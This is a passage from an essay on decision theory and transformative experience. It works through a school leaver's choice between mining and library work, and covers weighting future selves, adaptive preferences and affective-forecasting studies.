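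Steele and Stefánsson call it awareness growth when someone comes to recognise new possibilities. New parents may discover a kind of tiredness they had never imagined, in which they can still function reasonably well. Or they may realise that how much they enjoy other people's company now depends on how sociable their child is, which they had never thought relevant. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, finds "an important grain of truth" in Paul's challenge and also suggests understanding it as a matter of awareness, but according to Steele and Stefánsson he offers no model for making the decision.

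Steele and Stefánsson's model adds one more entry to the list of states, a catch-all that stands for everything the person hasn't thought of. To value it, she should ask how someone exactly like herself, but more aware, would judge it. If she knew the answer, she should accept it as her own. Since she doesn't, she averages over the possible answers. In symbols, if *v₁*, *v₂* and so on are the values that her more aware self might give to an outcome, then its value to her now is

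*P*(*v₁*) × *v₁* + *P*(*v₂*) × *v₂* + …

The formula holds only if she is sure that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change. She must also expect her probabilities for the various states to stay the same, and she must not care for its own sake which values she ends up with.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest using one's record in similar decisions to put probabilities on judgements about something one cannot describe. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, writing about environmental interventions, had proposed a version of Murphy's law in which surprises are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think a person can be more discriminating. In a change of career, for example, the surprises may be moderately good or moderately bad. An eighteen-year-old who has not yet had a career can remember how pleasant or unpleasant the surprises were when she changed schools and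 started a Saturday job.

Suppose she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1, which reduces her other two probabilities for the mine to 0.27 and 0.63. She thinks a surprise is equally likely to make a year there worth 8 or −10, an average of −1. This lowers the expected value of the mine as a job for life from 4.1 a year to 3.59. But it slightly raises the value of the trial, from 245.9 to 246.6, because she can stay if the surprise is good and leave if it is bad. She has to keep the two kinds of surprise separate in her calculation, because using only the average of −1 would leave out the chance that she would want to stay.

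This works only for surprises she can leave behind by quitting. She would still have a crushed hand or damaged lungs if she moved to the library, so the calculation must also include harm that outlasts the job.

### Relying on statistics about other people

Paul accepts that a person can list her possible utilities and assign probabilities to them, but she objects to the evidence used. A new experience, Paul writes, leaves people "without an internal guide". If the school leaver relies on statistics about miners instead, all her evidence about how much she would like the work is about other people. In *Transformative Experience* Paul argues that such a choice is inauthentic, because the person gives up deciding for herself and accepts "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". She compares it to following a moral code one doesn't believe in or the customs of a group whose values one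 doesn't share.

Pettigrew rejects the comparison. Someone who obeys her neighbours' moral code acts on their values instead of her own, whereas someone who reads a survey to predict her own reactions is trying to learn about herself. He suggests a test to tell the two apart. Suppose 70% of the people in a large survey value being a parent highly, and a reader concludes that there is a 70% chance that she would too. If she then learns that these people disagree with her about everything else, she will drop that estimate. She would have no reason to do so if she only wanted to follow the majority.

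Dougherty and colleagues discuss one of Paul's cases, in which Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable, but has one because the evidence shows that it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre, but they think Anne has simply changed her mind about what would satisfy her. In their view, deliberation can be first-personal because it involves imagining the experience from the inside, or because it aims at satisfying one's own desires. They think only the second has much to do with authenticity, and that a person can deliberate in that way while using evidence from other people.

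These replies answer the charge that the school leaver would be handing the decision to somebody else, but they don't remove all of Paul's worry. If Anne can only cite a survey to explain why she is having a child, she has explained why it is a good bet, but she may still feel that the life she is about to begin is a stranger's. This probably matters more to some people than to others, and it should matter less to someone who can try a job and leave. The school leaver would use statistics only to decide whether the mine was worth a year, and then she could judge from her own experience. Parents cannot try parenthood for a year, which may be why Paul's charge seems more serious for them.

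### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul's own solution keeps the usual calculation, but the utilities in it represent only the value of discovering what an experience is like, whether it turns out to be pleasant or not. Paul calls this the value of revelation. The school leaver cannot know what mining would be like, but she can know whether she wants to find out. On this view, a person chooses a transformative experience "for the sake of discovery itself", or declines it because she prefers not to discover how it would change her.

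Discovery also has value in the trial calculation, but only because she can act on what she learns about whether she likes the mine. If she could never leave, the information would be worth nothing to her. Paul's kind of value would remain even then. But the mine for life is worth 164 and the library 200, so the discovery would have to be worth more than 36, or over seven years of library work, for the mine to be the better choice. Curiosity about how mining feels might justify a week underground, but it seems a weak reason to spend 40 years there, since most of the discoveries would come early.

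Ulusoy (2018), in *Transformative Experiences and How to Live Life to the Fullest*, objects that a general taste for discovery doesn't help anyone choose between one new experience and another. Both jobs would be new to the school leaver, but so would joining the army or a convent. If she considers only how much she would discover, she will favour whichever option is most unlike her present life. She could use information from other people to judge which discoveries are worth making. Ulusoy argues that this may help with her ignorance about the experience, but not with the question of whether to acquire new preferences.

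*Choosing to be changed* criticises revelation on different grounds, using the example of Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is deciding whether to work in a war-zone hospital in Syria. She cannot know what the work would be like, but she knows that she values being a doctor and helping people in need. That gives her a good reason to go, however the work will feel. Paul allows for reasons of this kind, so the disagreement is mainly about how much weight discovery deserves, and for Julia it seems to deserve little. An eighteen-year-old has fewer settled commitments than Julia, but she may have some, such as a promise to look after her younger brother, who works at the mine.

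Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) note in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* that Paul concludes only that transformative choices cannot be rational under what she regards as our culture's model of rational choice, in which a person imagines each future and picks the one she would most like to live through. If the school leaver has other reasons for her choice, or evidence about her reactions that doesn't depend on imagining them, she needn't rely on revelation. Steele and Stefánsson would treat revelation as a last resort, because it reduces everything she hasn't thought of to the single fact that she will be surprised.

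Another suggestion is that the risk itself has value. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, begins with mountaineers, for whom a climb without danger would be a different and lesser achievement. She thinks something similar can be true of careers. A new teacher whose colleagues are jaded risks becoming jaded too, and if she doesn't, she can take a pride in her work that she could not have had without that risk.

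If Randell is right, this affects how the school leaver arrives at her utilities. Decision theorists commonly measure utilities by asking which gambles a person would accept. In the example, the library is worth 5 if she is indifferent between a sure year there and a gamble with a 3/7 chance of a year worth 9 and a 4/7 chance of a year worth 2. This method assumes that she cares only about the gamble's prizes, not about the gambling itself. Pettigrew concedes that willingness to take risks is an imperfect measure of desire, but thinks it works well enough most of the time. Randell replies that it may fail for transformative choices in particular. Someone who would be proud of having taken the risk will accept worse odds than her liking for the work justifies, and an observer will conclude that she likes mining more than she does. For most school leavers this distortion is probably small compared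 with their uncertainty about the work itself, but it could be large for those attracted by the danger.

### What a good year underground would show

Suppose she tries the mine and finds, after a year, that she values it at 9. If her tastes were fixed, she has learned that she was one of the lucky three in ten. But perhaps a year underground makes most people fond of the work, including many who would have hated it at first. In that case the year created her taste rather than revealing it, yet she would feel just as sure that she had discovered something about herself.

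The trial calculation leaves this possibility out. It counts each of the 39 remaining years as worth 9, which is her valuation after the trial. Judged by the tastes she had when she left school, a year in the mine may have been worth only 2, and 40 years only 80, against 200 for the library. The condition in Steele and Stefánsson's model that only her awareness changes would not hold either.

Duraj models learning a fixed taste separately from having a taste that evolves, and notes that choices made at a single time are not enough to tell the two apart. An observer who sees the school leaver happily sign on for another year at nineteen cannot tell whether she discovered a taste she already had or developed a new one. Comparing people who had tried both jobs in different orders would help. If about three in ten preferred the mine whichever job they did first, that would suggest the trials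 were revealing existing tastes. If most people preferred whichever job they had tried first, a year in either job would be creating the preference, and the school leaver's choice of where to spend her trial year would largely decide which job she came to prefer.

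## When the work changes what the worker wants

Joan, Maureen and Pat all started at the mine at eighteen. They are now thirty, and each says she would choose it again. The work had always suited Joan, as she discovered in her first month. Maureen disliked it at first, but years of relying on the same crew made her like it. Pat has never much enjoyed it, but there was no other job in town when she left school, and after a few years she got used to it and stopped thinking about working at the library.

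The calculations about a trial year apply only to Joan, because they assumed that tastes don't change. If Maureen had said at eighteen that she would rather work in the library, she would have been right.

Maureen's years underground were personally transformative if they changed her core preferences or values, and people may disagree about which of her preferences are core. Psychologists cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that people tend to regard their moral character and personality as most central to who they are. People also see an unwelcome change as more drastic than a welcome one. By that standard, a miner who comes to put loyalty to her crew above telling a safety inspector the truth has changed far more than one who only stops minding the dust.

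### Being glad afterwards

Suppose the school leaver could know exactly how each job would change her. The table gives each job's value to her as she is now and as she would be after some years in either one. It assumes that all the values are on one scale.

| | Value of the mine | Value of the library |
|---|---|---|
| Her present self | 4 | 6 |
| Her later self, if she becomes a miner | 8 | 3 |
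| Her later self, if she becomes a librarian | 2 | 7 |

Suppose a woman is choosing between becoming a librarian and becoming a miner, and she now prefers the library. If she becomes a miner, she will rate the mine 8 and the library 3. If she becomes a librarian, she will rate the library 7 and the mine 2, so she will be glad of her choice either way.

People often choose something because they expect to be glad they did. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of someone choosing between a well-paid job with eighty-hour weeks and a job that pays less but leaves time for her family. She realises that she will be glad if she takes the second job, and this seems a good reason to think she should. The same reasoning is plainly bad if she is deciding whether to take a drug that would make her happy with a series of disastrous decisions. Harman therefore sets aside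 cases in which the later gladness would be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence.

Puzzles remain even then for someone who likes her habit of challenging authority but knows that the Army Reserves would teach her to respect authority, and that she would come to value the change. Harman denies that "I'll be glad I did it" is a good reason to enlist, though she says it may look like one. By that reasoning, a person who would be glad whichever option she took, like the school leaver, should both take an option and not take it.

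Harman suggests that such reasoning might seem to rest on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It says that if a person reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will then be no worse placed to know the facts or judge their value, she should prefer it now. She would be treating her future self as an expert. But the principle applies only to someone who has already decided, since until then she cannot predict which preference she will have. It is also doubtful that the miner is an expert on the whole question. She knows far more about mining than the school leaver does, but no more about working in a library, and some of the rise from 4 to 8 comes from a change in what she cares about.

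Other people's gladness raises a similar difficulty. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they are glad that their particular children exist. An uncle who has spent his life with one crew may be unable to imagine wishing he had never met them, which would make him an equally doubtful witness about mining. A career adviser who steered the school leaver towards the mine also could not defend himself by pointing to her later approval. Pettigrew discusses this problem for "nudges", which push people towards an option while leaving them free to refuse it. If a nudge led to the change in a person's values, their later approval does little to justify it.

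Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always mistaken because it relies on the wrong comparison. The miner is glad because she values the mine at 8 and the library at 3, but that 3 reflects a miner's tastes. If the school leaver took the library job, she would develop a librarian's tastes and value that life at 7, so she should compare 8 with 7.

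Pettigrew illustrates the point with two menus. The first begins with a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with sorbet. The second begins with a pill that makes her hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and ends with chocolate. She will prefer chocolate whichever menu she chooses, but she should obviously choose the first, because she will love the dessert she gets.

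### Judging each life by the person who lives it

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), Bykvist bases his answer entirely on comparing 8 with 7. His example is a philosopher who can teach at Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. For Bykvist, the better life is the one the philosopher would favour more strongly while living it. By this rule, the mine is better for the school leaver. Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) applies the same idea to what it is prudent to do.

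Bykvist's rule can recommend a life that a person will wish she had not chosen. Suppose that if the school leaver became a librarian, she would be indifferent to her life, rating it 0, and would dislike the idea of mining, rating it −2. If she became a miner, she would rate her life 6 but a librarian's life 8. Either way, she would prefer the library. Bykvist would still say that mining is better for her, because she would favour her life as a miner but be indifferent to her life as a librarian. If regret made her unhappy as a miner, he thinks her rating of 6 would already reflect that.

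This seems right about the two later selves, but it leaves out the eighteen-year-old school leaver. Bykvist assumes for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, and says he is not dealing with conflicts between her attitudes at different times. The school leaver has such a conflict, because she values the mine at 4 now and might spend several years underground before she values it at 8.

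### Giving the later self a weight

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short essay on the main idea of his book, Pettigrew compares a person to a collective made up of her past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decisions for now and will later hand that power on. Pettigrew proposes that because her decisions affect the other selves, she owes their values some consideration, though she may give her own more.

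Suppose the school leaver gives her later self a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and her present self the rest. The mine then scores

(1 − *w*) × 4 + *w* × 8 = 4 + 4*w*,

and the library scores

(1 − *w*) × 6 + *w* × 7 = 6 + *w*.

The library and the mine score equally when *w* is 2/3. She should choose the library if *w* is lower and the mine if it is higher. If she ignores her later selves, the library wins by 6 to 4. If she considers only her later selves, the mine wins by 8 to 7, which is Bykvist's verdict.

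In Pettigrew's career example, Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. The council job suits her present values better because it leaves her some room to direct her own work, but police training would probably lead her to value conformity more. Pettigrew supposes that police work is worth 2 to her now and would be worth 18 after the change, while conservation is worth 6 throughout. If she gives her later values a weight of *w* and her present values a weight of 1 − *w*, police work scores 2 + 16*w* and conservation scores 6, so she should choose police work when *w* is more than 1/4.

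That low threshold depends on a very large change in Aneri. At the start of the book, Pettigrew says that police work would fit her changed values only "very slightly better" than conservation fits her present ones. If police work were worth 7 to her later self instead of 18, the threshold would be 4/5, and most people in her position would probably choose conservation.

### Who sets the weight

The school leaver has to set *w* herself, at eighteen, and there are reasons to set it high or low. If she counts all 40 years of her working life equally and expects her tastes to change after the first year, her later self gets 39/40 of the weight. The mine then scores higher, by about 7.9 to 7.0. But she may feel that her later self is a stranger, whose tastes shouldn't decide how she lives.

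Pettigrew thinks a person choosing an occupation may reasonably give less weight to a self whose values are further from her current ones. He draws on Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who signs a document giving the land he will inherit to the peasants who work it. The nobleman makes his wife promise not to cancel the document, even if he later begs her to. He later becomes conservative and begs her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, as if the older man had no authority to release her from a promise to the younger one.

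The school leaver's choice could depend on how far each later self's values are from her present ones. If she gives each later self a weight of 0.7, the mine scores 6.8 and the library 6.7. But the miner's valuations differ from her present ones by 4 and 3, while the librarian's differ by only 2 and 1. If she therefore lowers the miner's weight to 0.6, the mine's score falls to 6.4, below the library's.

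Weighting by closeness protects people from abandoning their values whenever other values would be easier to satisfy, but it also counts against changes they would welcome. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it a little less, and who could become more like his friend Gail by spending time with her. Similarly, an eighteen-year-old who thinks herself selfish might want working in the mine to change her. She could reasonably give more weight to the values she would have as a miner because they differ from her current ones.

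In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance because, as a matter of strict rationality, it requires only that the weights given to a person's different selves add up to one. In Pettigrew's book, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to selves similar to his present one allows him to bind himself to the charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same weighting, she should commit the money to portraits, although it seems at least as reasonable to favour her later and better values.

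Pettigrew could add a rule that better values get more weight, but then the answer would depend mostly on a judgement about which values are better. Burri doubts that decision theory can do much more than this. The formula still helps the school leaver see what she and someone else disagree about. If her mother recommends the library and her uncle recommends the mine, they may agree about every number in the table and disagree only about whether *w* is above 2/3.

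Some of her present preferences may also matter less to her once she knows she will lose them. Bykvist distinguishes desires for things we want only as long as the desire lasts from ideals, which we want fulfilled even if we stop holding them. If she wants the library because she likes quiet, she has little reason to secure quiet for a time when she will no longer care about it. If she wants the library because she believes everyone in the town should have books, she wants them to have books even after she stops believing this, just as an honest person wants to be honest even if she stops valuing honesty.

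### Whether the numbers share a scale

Everything so far depends on the miner's 8 being more than the librarian's 7. The usual way of measuring utilities, by the gambles a person would accept, doesn't guarantee this, because the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we subtract 2 from both of the miner's values, the resulting 6 and 1 describe her choices exactly as well as 8 and 3 did. But the mine now scores 4 + 2*w*, which is less than the library's 6 + *w* at every weight up to 1.

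One way to compare the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves is to score each self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that someone could then raise the score of his lemon ice cream just by imagining a torture worse than any he had thought of before.

Another idea is to look for a preference that the change hasn't affected. The miner's preference for chocolate ice cream over vanilla may be exactly as strong as it was when she was eighteen. Pettigrew agrees that this would set the unit, but it wouldn't set the zero, because the miner's outcomes are whole lives, each of which includes a job, and she now values every one of them differently.

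He proposes instead that she compare the change in her valuation of one outcome with a gap between two outcomes. Suppose the miner remembers how much more she used to value the library than the mine, a gap of 2. She judges that her valuation of the mine has since risen by twice that gap, and that her valuation of the library has fallen by one and a half times as much. From the original 4 and 6, these judgements give 8 and 3. (Pettigrew asks only for judgements that two such differences are equal, but the principle is the same.)

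A woman whose work has changed what she wants might be able to compare her old and new opinions of the job. A school leaver considering mining has not been through that change, so she would have to ask miners who accurately remember their first opinion of the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports L. A. Paul's doubt that people can make such comparisons well, with evidence from how disabled people judge their own welfare. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, when the person's difficulty is that she wants to see the future life as her own.

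Bykvist is less worried about comparison, since people easily say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also distinguishes favouring a life from being indifferent to it, and indifference would be a natural zero if it had the same value for everyone. Pettigrew denies that we can assume it has the same value for two people. Aneri and Blandine may both be indifferent to whether the tree outside is an ash or an oak, but it doesn't follow that they give it equal utility. In practice, the school leaver can probably tell a life she would love from one she would merely put up with, but she would be unwise to rely on a difference as small as 8 versus 7.

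### Easing in, committing and aspiring

Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that no calculation could settle what she called "big decisions." A big decision changes the beliefs and desires a person would use to evaluate it, and the person can't easily undo it. She advised acting reasonably instead of trying to find the best option, by making the change less abrupt and keeping a way back, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Pettigrew and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both discuss her work.

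The school leaver could try the mine on a summer contract. This is good advice if her tastes stay much the same, but the work may change them so that she no longer wants to leave. Suppose she values the mine at 4 and the library at 6, and each year underground raises the first value by 0.4 and lowers the second by 0.3. After one year she still prefers the library, by 5.7 to 4.4, and will leave if she can. After three years she prefers the mine, by 5.2 to 5.1, and after ten by 8 to 3. If she signs on for three years at a time, she may never want to leave once she is free to, although at eighteen she might have refused to let her preferences change in this way.

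According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Chang distinguishes between changes that an experience causes and changes that a person makes in the act of choosing. Chang thinks that when a person's other reasons don't settle a choice, she can commit herself to one option and so give herself a further reason for it. If the school leaver's weight is exactly 2/3, or she cannot say whether it is above or below that, she could commit herself to mining and become someone for whom it is the right choice. Many philosophers doubt that willing something can create a reason to do it. Even on Chang's view, commitment cannot outweigh strong reasons against an option, so it would not make mining the right choice for a school leaver whose lungs were already weak.

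Agnes Callard's account applies to someone who wants to acquire a value she can only partly see. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who aspires to appreciate wine starts tasting it before she knows what there is to appreciate. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they are provisional and directed at a good she does not yet fully grasp. The school leaver might suspect that helping strangers find what they need to know is valuable, and take the library job to learn to care about it properly. If she came to love the work, she would have achieved something she had been working towards. Maureen's love of mining is just as real, although neither she nor anyone else was aiming at it.

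A person's later approval of a job should count for more if they aspired to the values behind that approval than if they only predicted they would acquire them, because they already wanted to see the job that way. But aspiration doesn't help someone who aspires to neither job, and people who do aspire can end up with different values from the ones they sought. For example, a woman who took a job underground hoping to learn what loyalty was might come to love the overtime pay without learning about loyalty.

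Julia, the doctor who thought of going to Syria, could look instead to who she already was. *Choosing to be changed* calls this her practical identity, meaning the values, roles and commitments she endorses. Someone who gives up a football match to sit with a bereaved friend does it because that is what a friend does, not because she has calculated which evening she would enjoy more. The school leaver may have a similar reason, besides any promise about her brother, if she has always been the one in her family who teaches the younger children to read. The paper adds that people can often give such reasons to others affected by their decision, whereas curiosity about a new life may not satisfy those others.

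A choice made on these grounds can remain justified however the job changes her. It may still turn out badly for her, and she may later stop identifying with the commitment behind it. Her commitments to her brother at the mine and to the children at the library may also conflict. She then has to decide which matters more to her, and at eighteen she may still be finding that out.

### When contentment comes from having no choice

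Pat did none of this. She had only one job open to her, and she came to terms with it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster examined preferences that people adjust, without noticing, to what they can get, like the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Elster contrasted them with those of a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. He asked why anyone judging a society should count the satisfaction of wants that people formed because they lacked options.

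Suppose Pat left school with the same valuations as the school leaver, 4 for the mine and 6 for the library. She still values the mine at 4 but now values the library at only 3, so she can sincerely say she prefers the mine. Yet she values her life as a miner no more than she expected to at eighteen. By Pettigrew's method, the mine scores 4 at every weight and the library scores at least 6. Bykvist would compare her 4 with a librarian's 7. Neither method counts her lower valuation of the library in the mine's favour.

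If Pat had instead talked herself into valuing the mine at 8, both methods would give it full credit, and neither would distinguish her from Maureen.

Pettigrew sees the danger, which he calls the Stoic objection. Suppose bad ventilation makes the mine worth 2 to a miner's past and present selves. A campaign could improve it until it was worth 4 to them and to her future self. Alternatively, she could let herself come to love the mine as it is. If the three selves have equal weight, she should drop the campaign whenever her future self would value the unreformed mine at more than

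3 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 8.

Pettigrew finds such conclusions intolerable when a person comes to value oppressive conditions, and says we might give such a self no weight. But we would first need to know which conditions are oppressive, and we cannot learn that from her preferences.

For this reason, Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), looked for a standard other than people's preferences. She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for many years. The men earned more and could move on to skilled work, which was closed to the women. Jayamma seems to have accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum argued that her acceptance did not make the arrangement fair, and that a society should be judged partly by what people are able to do and be, including whether they can stay healthy and seek work on equal terms.

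Critics worry that this makes it too easy to overrule people. Serene Khader has argued that someone who seems to have accepted deprivation has often used sound judgement to choose among bad options. Elizabeth Barnes has pointed out that others can use the idea of adaptive preference to dismiss disabled people who say their lives go well. Donald Bruckner has defended adaptive preferences that a person endorses on reflection. After all, nearly everyone adjusts their hopes to what is possible, and a woman who still longed at fifty to be a ballet dancer would be no better off for it.

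The critics are right that Pat's contentment matters. It is good evidence that she isn't miserable, and if she says the crew's company makes up for the dust, nobody in the town is better placed to know. It is much weaker evidence that she would have done worse in a library, or that the town treated her well. Where the mine is the only employer, the decisions belong to the council, which could open a library, and the owners, who could improve the ventilation. If they treated the miners' contentment as a reason to do neither, they would benefit from waiting until people stopped wanting anything else.

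Elster thought that necessity cannot have produced a want if the person is free to act otherwise. The council could therefore learn more by opening a library and offering Pat a post there at her present wage than by asking her again whether she is happy. If she worked there for a few months and then went back to the mine, her preference for mining would deserve much more weight. If she refused the post without trying it, her refusal would be harder to interpret, because after twelve years her friends and pension are at the mine.

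## How well people predict which work will suit them

If the council offered Pat a library post, she would have to guess how she would feel in it, much as the school leaver must with both jobs. Psychologists call this kind of guess about future feelings affective forecasting. They test it by asking people how they expect to feel and comparing the answers with what those people, or others in the same position, report later.

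### Predicting how a setback at work will feel

An assistant professor at an American university usually works for several years before the university decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent post. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared how happy people expected to be after that decision with how happy others were after it. At the University of Texas at Austin, 33 assistant professors still awaiting the decision predicted how happy they would be in general after each outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7. A separate group of 47 people who had won tenure in the previous ten years, and 20 who had failed to, reported how happy they were.

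| | Predicted with tenure | Reported with tenure | Predicted without tenure | Reported without tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Years six to ten | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

For the first five years, the professors expected success and failure to differ by about 2.5 points. The real difference was about 0.5 points, which could easily have been due to chance. Their predictions for the later years were roughly right.

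Gilbert and colleagues think people recover from disappointment faster than they expect because they don't foresee how well they will explain it away. Some of their evidence comes from voters in the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of the losing candidate expected to rate their happiness 4.07 a month later, but they rated it 5.33. They also expected their opinion of the winner, George Bush, to stay the same, but their rating of him rose from 2.93 to 3.60 before he took office. Only 25 voters answered the second survey. Still, Pat's declining opinion of the library may have a similar cause, since she too had to live with an outcome she hadn't wanted.

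The tenure result is also weaker than its fame suggests. Only seven of the people denied tenure had heard the decision within the previous five years. The study also compared one group's predictions of how they would feel with a different group's reports of how they felt. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the people who most dreaded being denied tenure may have worked hardest to get it. If so, many of those who were denied it may never have minded the prospect much.

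These professors also already knew what teaching was like, and misjudged only how they would react to losing the job. If the library turns the school leaver down, she will probably get over it sooner than she expects. The study is much weaker evidence about whether she would enjoy eight hours a day at the desk.

### Whether the studies exaggerate the error

In most forecasting studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general some time afterwards. Later they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) argues that many people misunderstand the first question. Because they have just imagined the event, they predict how they will feel when they think about it, which the later question doesn't measure.

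To test this, Levine and colleagues surveyed students before and after the 2008 American presidential election, and analysed the answers of the 394 who preferred one of the two main candidates. The students overestimated how much the result would affect their happiness in general, but they predicted much more accurately how happy they would feel about Barack Obama's victory.

Levine and colleagues pooled 84 studies with 9,870 participants. When researchers asked about general happiness after a delay, people had overestimated their feelings by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large error by the usual conventions. When researchers asked about feelings toward the event itself, the average error was 0.37 standard deviations after a delay and almost zero immediately afterwards, and neither differed reliably from zero.

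Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert replied that this analysis omitted some studies and misclassified others. By their calculation, the error for questions about the event itself was 0.50 immediately after the event and 0.53 after a delay. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues defend their classification and note that the general question after a delay still produces the largest error.

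Part of the dispute was about whether two minutes counts as a delay, so Levine and colleagues ran an experiment. One group read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole story. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Others read the whole story. Those who rated their feelings at once averaged 4.33, but those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. Readers at first felt about as bad as the first group had predicted, but the feeling faded quickly once something else took their attention.

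Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, found a similar pattern among 643 students waiting for an exam grade and 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. People predicted how strongly they would feel about the event better than how often they would have those feelings or how it would affect their mood. The error about mood grew over time.

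Most voters rarely think about the governor, but a miner can hardly forget about the mine during a shift. The school leaver's feelings about the work will therefore take up much more of her life than a voter's feelings about a governor, and she may be right to give them more weight. After a few years, though, she may rarely notice the dust. None of these experiments followed people through years of daily work, so they don't show how well anyone predicts this change.

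They also mostly measured how far predictions were from the truth, but choosing well depends on ranking the options correctly. Suppose she expects to rate the mine 3 and the library 7, but would actually rate them 5 and 6. She is wrong about both but still picks the job she would enjoy more. Her mistake harms her only if it leads her to give up too much for the library, such as a much higher wage at the mine.

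Other errors could reverse the order. Lench and colleagues note that people underestimate how much they will enjoy talking to a stranger when they have to make a good impression. Someone who dreads the issue desk for that reason might rank the library too low. Choosing can also mislead her, because she compares two jobs side by side but will then live with only one. As Anvari, Olsen and colleagues explain in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Hsee and Zhang argued in 2004 that this makes people mispredict their feelings. The library's two extra days of holiday may look important next to the mine's terms, but she might never think about them once she had no other contract to compare them with.

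### Predicting how much one will change

The school leaver must also predict how much she will change over a whole career. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared the predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that 18-year-olds and 28-year-olds, for example, were describing the same decade of life. At every age, people expected less change than the older group remembered.

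"The End of History Illusion" (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports that people expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older said they had changed over the past ten. This was true of personality in a sample of 7,519 people, and of basic values, such as security and success, in a sample of 2,717. It was also true of preferences in a sample of 7,130, who answered questions about their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby, and about who their best friend was. For values and preferences, the difference was largest among the young.

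Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the finding that people underestimate how much they will change would be easier to believe with data on real change instead of memories. Quoidbach and colleagues had a partial answer from the records of 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the agreement between the two tests was 0.52. In Quoidbach and colleagues' own sample, the agreement between people's present personality and the one they remembered was 0.51, and between their present personality and the one they predicted, 0.65. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little, though the two samples had taken different tests.

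This comparison has a problem, because people can expect to change without knowing in which direction. If someone is as likely to become two points more outgoing as two points less, her best single guess is that she will stay the same. Such guesses will always show less change than actually occurs, even if nobody underestimates how much they will change. Quoidbach and colleagues therefore asked another 1,163 people how much they thought they would "change as a person", and these people also expected less change than older people remembered. This question avoids the problem of direction, but the comparison again relies on memory.

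The evidence about preferences is probably the most convincing, since people are unlikely to falsely remember having had a different best friend. But the survey participants were volunteers who had visited a television show's website, and about four-fifths were women.

If the finding is right, the school leaver will probably change more by the age of thirty than she now expects. How much weight she gives her later self could therefore matter more than she thinks. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* adds that people tend to expect their well-being to change but assume their personality will stay much the same. She may wonder whether working in the mine will make her happy without considering that it might change her personality. But the surveys measured only how much people change, so she cannot learn from them how much of the change would come from the job.

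### Asking someone who has tried it

A report from someone already doing a job can partly replace a person's own attempt to imagine it. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested how useful such reports are. In the first experiment, described in National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Some predicted how much they would enjoy the date from the man's profile and photograph, and others only from how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. After predicting, each woman received the information she had lacked, so they all had the same kinds of information before their dates.

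The women who had relied on another woman's report made errors about half as large. This comparison used the predictions of only 25 women, but a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted their reactions to an evaluation by a peer, had a similar result. Yet the students thought that information about the event would have given them better predictions than another person's report, and so did independent judges.

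In Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert draws a very general conclusion. He says that another person's enjoyment of an experience is a better guide to one's own than any facts about what the experience involves. Whether this holds for jobs depends on how much people's tastes in jobs differ. Suppose that a person's enjoyment of an option is the sum of its general appeal and her own particular taste for it. If general appeal varies between options with variance *A*, and particular tastes vary with variance *T*, the correlation between two people's enjoyment is

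*A* ÷ (*A* + *T*).

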